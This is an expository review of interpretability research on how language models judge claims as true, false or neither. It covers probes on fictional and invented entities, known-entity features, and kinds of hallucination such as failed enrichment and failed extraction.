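The best evidence from fiction comes from Ying and colleagues. They had Gemini 3 Pro write paired true and false claims about fictional worlds, roughly 600 of each, and removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. They did the same for definitions, facts about the world and logical inferences, and adapted an existing dataset for ethical claims. They ran most of their tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and repeated the main ones on smaller Llama and Qwen models.

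Ying and colleagues found that a linear probe separated true from false claims within each category with an AUC above 0.95. Probes also transferred well between categories, so a probe trained on facts about the world could largely separate claims that are true in a story from claims that are false in it. The hidden states therefore contain a true-or-false signal for fictional claims, even though Dies and colleagues would label all of these claims "neither".

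This result is a problem for the idea that a probe measures only how familiar a subject is. Because the claims come in pairs, the true and false groups should involve equally familiar characters and places. The result would make sense if the model compares each claim with stored attributes, since it has stored what Frodo carried and where he took it. But a looser association between Frodo and Mordor might be enough for some claims, and a separate process could have learned its verdicts from text about the stories.

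An AUC measured only on fictional claims also doesn't show how their scores compare with those of real claims. Suppose a probe gives real truths a score of 9, real falsehoods 2, fictional truths 6 and fictional falsehoods 5. It ranks every truth above every falsehood within each category, but with a threshold of 7 it would label every fictional claim false. A model could thus represent both what is true in a story and that the story is not real.

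Ying and colleagues found evidence for both shared and separate signals. After removing the directions that worked for every category, they still found directions that worked well for one category but hardly at all for the others. Steering along the category-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering along the shared direction slightly lowered it. The signal that fiction shares with fact may therefore be easy to read but not what the model uses to answer.

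Models can also classify entities as real or fictional. Sutradhar and Roger gave models prompts such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability of "real" as the next word. They tested 24 real entities, known fictional ones, and invented ones like the "Ondari River". For the fictional and invented groups separately, they subtracted the group's average probability from the average for the real entities, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

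Qwen3-8B separated real entities well from both fictional and invented ones, so a model can store many attributes of Hogwarts and still classify it as fictional. Training Qwen3-8B on documents about a single false fact weakened this ability, while training it to accept facts from the prompt left most of it intact. The high separation for invented names doesn't show that the model knows they are invented, because it might answer "fictional" for any name it doesn't recognise. Testing it on obscure real rivers would show whether it does this.

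### Claims that could separate the explanations

A more direct test would be to train the three-way probe on real and invented claims only, then apply it to fictional ones. If the "neither" signal marks unfamiliar names or failed recall, the probe should classify "Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" as true and "Bikini Bottom is located in the Sahara" as false. If the signal marks the lack of a real-world truth value, the probe should classify both as "neither". The datasets of Dies and colleagues already contain most of the claims needed.

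Adding "In the cartoon" before each claim would then make the context explicit. This should weaken a signal for missing real-world truth, because the claim is now about a real cartoon. The prefix should change little for Norminsk, because the model has stored nothing about such a cartoon.

Claims that combine an invented name with a real one would test the comparison hypothesis more closely. In the toy network, a claim such as "Norminsk is located in India" would get the same score for any country. If a probe on a real model consistently gave one country a higher score, the model might be inferring the location from the sound of the name. Testing many invented names, some Indian-sounding and some Peruvian-sounding, would show how much the sound affects the verdict.

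## What happens to the verdict when recall fails

A model can't recall where Norminsk is because it has stored nothing about the name. Recall can also fail for real places, and for other reasons. A model that completes "Surat is located in" with "Pakistan" may have stored no country for Surat, may have linked Surat strongly to Pakistan, or may have stored India but failed to retrieve it. The wrong answer is the same in all three cases, but if the model judges claims by comparing the stated country with the one it recalls, each failure should affect its verdict on "Surat is located in India" differently.

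Researchers have mostly studied recall failures in the answers that models produce, often in open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Most of these studies did not test verdicts on complete claims, so we have to infer much of how recall failures affect those verdicts.

### Features that mark known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model detects whether it can recall anything about a name. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

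They then used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ(x) dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, aⱼ(x) measures how active feature j is, and b is a constant vector. For every feature, the researchers compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names. A feature that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would have a separation score of 0.85.

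The best features worked for all four kinds of entity and appeared in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These examples would also fit a second feature that marks odd spellings and phrases rather than missing attributes. The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active on these songs more often, and the known-entity features less often. This is better evidence that the unknown-entity features mark missing attributes, although a new song title can also be an unusual phrase.

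To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and changed its hidden states at the end of each name and in the tokens that close the question. Adding the unknown-entity direction to those states made the model refuse almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly less common and could lead the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

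The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so they could have disturbed much else in the model. But the researchers also made a less drastic change, editing the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals became much rarer, which supports the same conclusion.

The features also seem to control how much information the model extracts from the name. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

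These features should be equally active when the model reads a complete claim, because later words can't change the model's state at the name. If attention heads at the object or the full stop also respond to these features, little information about an unfamiliar town would reach the position where the model forms its verdict. This second step is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues measured attention only where the model predicts an attribute.

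### Is there a default verdict?

A model that retrieves nothing about a town might reject every claim about it, accept every claim, or treat them all as neither true nor false. In the toy comparison network, a claim about such a town gets the same score whichever country it names, so the verdict depends only on where the threshold is. Evidence from real models doesn't point to a single default either.

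A refusal resembles the verdict "neither", but a model refuses when it has to supply an answer, and a claim already contains one. A model that refuses to give a town's location might still accept the statement that the town is in India.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity. It favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, and adding the known-entity direction slightly strengthened this preference. Some models tend to prefer "yes", as Qwen3-0.6B did when it judged logical conclusions, so this result may be weak evidence about familiarity. The question also asked about knowing an entity, not about whether a claim about it is true.

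*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) is more relevant because it gives models complete sentences to check. Models detected a smaller share of false sentences when they were worse at filling in a missing object. That would fit a default of "true", but the detection rate would also fall if models guessed at random when they lacked the fact. To tell these apart, we would need to know how often the same models rejected true sentences about facts they couldn't complete.

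The verdicts that probes read from a model's internal activations are just as ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied two probes to claims with invented names in the same Qwen model, and one mostly gave "false" while the other mostly gave "neither". The verdict a model appears to default to therefore depends heavily on the probe's labels and threshold.

Steering could test directly whether the verdict depends on what attention copies from the name. Researchers could add the unknown-entity direction to the model's activations at "Surat", then use a fixed truth probe to score the claims that Surat is in India and that it is in Peru. If the verdict does depend on what is copied, the two scores should move closer together, and the point where they meet would show the default verdict. If the scores stay apart, the model must be using information that this direction doesn't control, such as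 a link from India back to Surat. Adding random directions of the same length would serve as a control.

### When the model retrieves a wrong attribute

Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* uses this example to argue that a strong link can produce an error by the same process as a correct answer. (The paper's own example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. He taught there but studied elsewhere.)

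The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 prompts based on Wikidata. To find out which errors relied on the subject, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the predicted probabilities before and after blocking, and KL measures how far one is from the other. It is zero if blocking changes nothing. The researchers labelled an error an associated hallucination if its KL value exceeded the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

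This threshold is rather strict. Suppose blocking the subject gives values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three correct answers. The average is 0.4, so an error with a value of 0.35 would count as unassociated, even though it depends more on the subject than the correct answer with a value of 0.2 does. The unassociated group may therefore include many errors that depend partly on a learned link.

Associated hallucinations were much more common for famous subjects, rising from 1% of LLaMA's answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views to 14% for those with the most. Unassociated hallucinations fell from 94% to 34%. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about three in ten errors for the most viewed subjects, compared with one in 95 for the least viewed.

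Associated hallucinations depend strongly on attention to the subject by definition, so their similarity to correct answers in this respect isn't evidence. Other measurements depend less on how the labels were defined. The subject's hidden-state vectors were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but roughly 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated ones. At the end of the prompt in layer 25, the states for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, as did those for associated hallucinations, compared with about 0.5 for unassociated ones. When the model retrieves little about the subject, the state seems to reflect mostly the wording that the prompts share.

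### Why detectors miss these errors

The researchers then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time. They also tested two simple measures, the probability of the answer and the subject's page views. The table shows each method's AUC.

| Information used | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
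| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Scores for associated hallucinations in LLaMA ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The simple measures were at chance, while the detectors that used the model's internals scored 0.58 to 0.69. That is too low for a reliable fact checker, but the internal states did contain some information about which answers were correct.

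Detectors score high on unassociated hallucinations, but they could do nearly as well by recognising obscure subjects, without any information about whether a particular answer was true. Page views alone gave an AUC of 0.87 in LLaMA.

Training LLaMA to refuse gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned it to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that led to associated ones, no more than the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of the new prompts that led to them.

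These results are the main evidence for the paper's conclusion that hidden states mainly reflect recall rather than truth. The conclusion fits the detectors the paper tested, but those detectors appear to read the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the object appears. The state after "Barack Obama was born in the city of" is the same whether the next word is "Chicago" or "Honolulu", so a detector there can't tell whether the city in the sentence matches the one the model has stored.

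A truth probe on a complete claim reads the model's internal state after the object, when the model may have already compared the object with what it has stored about the subject. So a probe might catch the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago even though a detector missed the model's own error.

### A wrong link does not always win

*Inside-Out*, an earlier study by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), suggests that a model's hidden states can favour the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one a much higher probability. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states produced when a model reads a question followed by a candidate answer. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76.

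| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above the wrong ones. If hidden states reflected only the strength of a learned link, "BMW" should have scored highest. Answering "BMW" is the sort of error that the associated category describes, although Gekhman and colleagues didn't use the attention-blocking test to confirm this.

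There are two reasons for caution. The question contains the word "Volvo", so the probe could have favoured a candidate with a matching name. The probe also scored "Volvo Buses" below 0.5, so although it ranked the answers well, using 0.5 as the threshold for "true" would have led it to call every candidate false, including the correct ones.

Ordinary sets of true and false claims may rarely test this kind of failure. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* compared its constructed false sentences with the objects that models filled in themselves. For a typical relation, the two matched in 3.17% of cases, versus 0.775% by chance. Most of the false sentences therefore named an object the model would not have produced. A false sentence like "Barack Obama was born in Lima" may be easier for a model to reject than an error it would make itself.

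A better test would turn each associated hallucination into a claim, pair it with the correct one, and apply a truth probe trained on other facts. Each hypothesis predicts a different result:

- If the model compares the stated city with the wrong one it retrieved, the false claim should score higher, and the AUC should fall below 0.5.
- If the probe measures only how strongly the model recalls something about the subject, both claims should score about the same, and the AUC should be near 0.5.
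- If reading "Honolulu" helps the model retrieve the right attribute, or if separate components form the verdict, the true claim could still score higher.

### Failed enrichment and failed extraction

A model may also have stored the right attribute without producing it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, separated errors by where recall failed. They converted the output of every MLP layer at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary. If the right answer never reached the top 1%, they treated the error as failed enrichment. If it did, the model seemed to have retrieved the answer but failed to extract it later.

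| Model | Prompts answered correctly | Errors from failed enrichment | Errors from failed extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J | 27% | 67% | 33% |

On these figures, most of the errors in Llama-2 and Pythia concerned facts that the models had at least partly retrieved. But the criterion is generous. In Llama-2, the top 1% contains 320 tokens, and the answer can enter it at any of 32 layers. If a token's rank were random and independent at each layer, the chance of this happening at least once would be

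1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28

The layers are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower. Still, some errors counted as failed extraction may involve facts the model never stored.

Yu and colleagues found causal support for this distinction by swapping individual states between runs in which the model favoured the wrong answer and runs in which added noise made it favour the right one. Early MLP layers at the subject mattered most for failed enrichment, and late attention layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for failed extraction.

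Failed enrichment doesn't prove that the model has stored nothing, because an MLP layer may contain an entry that doesn't respond to this mention of the name. Failed extraction also overlaps with associated hallucination. In these errors, the wrong object was tied more strongly to the subject than the right one (1.69 compared with 1.17, on a measure based on the similarity of their input vectors). A model could retrieve both Chicago and Honolulu for Obama and then extract the wrong city.

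In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) used a stricter sign that a model has stored a fact: it answers correctly when the prompt is worded differently. Llama-2-7B-chat completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the information provided.

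They then tracked the right answer's rank across the layers at the end of the prompt. Averaged over relations, the right answer ranked first at some point before the final layer in 78% of cases when the model answered correctly, and in 31% when it failed on the same facts. So in most failures the right answer never ranked first, but in some it did in the middle layers and later layers suppressed it.

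Suppression in the last layers might not affect the internal verdict, which a probe can read in the middle of the network. Failed extraction at "in" might not affect it either, since heads at the object or the full stop could still retrieve the attribute. Failed enrichment is more likely to affect the verdict, because it leaves little for heads at any position to copy from the subject. A correct verdict would then have to rely on a link from the object or on some other store.

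Jiang and colleagues' pairs of prompts would make a good test because each pair holds the fact constant while recall succeeds with one wording and fails with the other. Researchers could add "mathematics" or a wrong field to both prompts about Barrow and compare the probe's scores. If the gap between the true and false versions were smaller with the wording that the model failed to complete, the verdict would seem to depend on the same retrieval as the completion. If the gap were the same with both wordings, either the verdict doesn't use that retrieval or the failure comes after the point where the verdict gets its information.

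### Supplying the first token

A claim includes an object, which may help the model retrieve a fact that it couldn't recall unaided. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured how much just the first token of the right answer helps. They placed that token at the start of the model's response and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions.

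For answers of at least two tokens, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was 40–50% in all but the three least accurate models. A random first token made every model less accurate, so the benefit didn't come simply from starting the model's response.

The cue also narrows the choice of answers, so a model that has not stored which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can guess "Paris" if the cue shows that the answer starts with "P". To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They included only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates, and compared first tokens to which the model had assigned similar probabilities.

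Both cues, the correct start and the plausible wrong one, made the four tested models change their answers at similar rates. But the models continued the correct start more confidently, with lower average entropy, on 60–67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the correct start, together with the question, activates something that a plausible wrong start doesn't.

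The advantage is modest and usually too small to overcome the model's own error. When the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose among the results by its own scores, accuracy rose only slightly. The model continued the correct start more confidently than most alternatives, but usually less confidently than the wrong start it had originally favoured. If it judged complete claims in a similar way, it would tend to score the truth above a random falsehood but below its preferred mistake. This remains a prediction, because the study measured outputs rather than hidden states.

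### Recognising an answer that the model does not produce

The Volvo question was one of about 1,700 in Gekhman and colleagues' study. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on facts about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then calculated

K = correct–incorrect pairs ranked in the right order / all such pairs

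In the Volvo example, two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs. The probe ordered all eight correctly, so K was 1. Ranking the candidates by the probability of generating them ordered only three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375.

On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best method based on the model's output. The difference was 57% in Gemma but only 14% in Llama. The probability that the model assigned to "True" when asked about an answer also ranked the candidates better than its probability of generating them, in every combination of model and relation.

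In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. How remarkable this is depends on how many different wrong answers the model gave. A probe that ranked at random would put the correct answer first one time in five if there were four wrong answers, but very rarely if there were hundreds. Shared words could also have helped the probe, as with "Volvo". But the correct answers in its training examples were ones the model had produced readily, so any bias toward likely answers should have worked against answers the model never produced.

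Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the object after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it. The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts reliably. The test for reliable recall was strict, since the model had to answer four questions about each fact, two in each direction.

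Obscurity mainly affected whether the model could recall the facts it had encoded. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The model may have inferred some answers from the surrounding text, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. If these results hold for true-or-false claims, a large model judging a claim about an obscure subject may often fail to recall a fact it has encoded.

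Reversed questions give clearer evidence that models can recognize facts they fail to recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question asked for the object, but 74% when it asked for the subject. On multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. This fits the earlier inference that one-directional recall should harm completion more than judgment. But choosing among four options is easier than judging a single claim, because the model only has to prefer the right option to three wrong ones and doesn't need a threshold that works across different facts.

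### What recognition implies for the comparison hypothesis

A link that is too weak to produce an answer could still support a comparison. Suppose the model's state just before it answers scores BMW at 5, Volvo Buses at 2 and Stellantis, another car maker, at 1. The model would answer BMW. But if it judged one statement naming Volvo Buses and another naming Stellantis by looking up each company's score, it would favour the one naming Volvo Buses.

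The same scores would favour BMW over Volvo Buses. The cueing results fit this account, because the correct start usually beat a matched alternative but not the model's own choice. The account has a harder time explaining the 9% of questions in Gekhman and colleagues' study, where the correct answer beat every wrong answer the model had produced. Something else must have contributed to the probe's score in the cases that weren't due to chance or shared words.

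That contribution could still come from recall. When the model reads "Volvo Buses", its MLP layers may retrieve facts about the company, including a link to the B58. The object might also help attention heads find an attribute in the subject's vector that they had missed. Alternatively, the model could have learned the verdict separately. If a model recognizes an answer it failed to produce, this shows that its verdict can use information that its own answer did not, but the verdict may still depend on stored facts.

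Researchers could separate these explanations by blocking retrieval at each name in turn, using only facts that a probe recognises but the model doesn't produce. If blocking retrieval at the object removed the correct answer's advantage, the extra information would have come from there.

The table gives the verdict a comparison should produce after each failure. "Measured" is the internal verdict on a claim someone else supplies.

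| Failure | What the model has stored | What it retrieves | Expected internal verdict | Measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | No relevant attribute | Nothing, or a guess based on the name | The same score whichever object the claim names, with no fixed default | Partly. Probes on claims with invented names disagree about the default. |
| Wrong attribute retrieved | A strong link to a wrong object, perhaps alongside the right one | The wrong object | The matching false claim scores as true, and the correct claim as false | Not directly. The detection tests used the models' own answers. |
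| Right attribute not reached | The right attribute | Too little of it, or a competing attribute | The correct claim scores higher if reading the object helps retrieval, but perhaps not high enough to count as true | Partly. Probes often rank correct answers above wrong ones, but the tests did not separate failed enrichment from failed extraction. |
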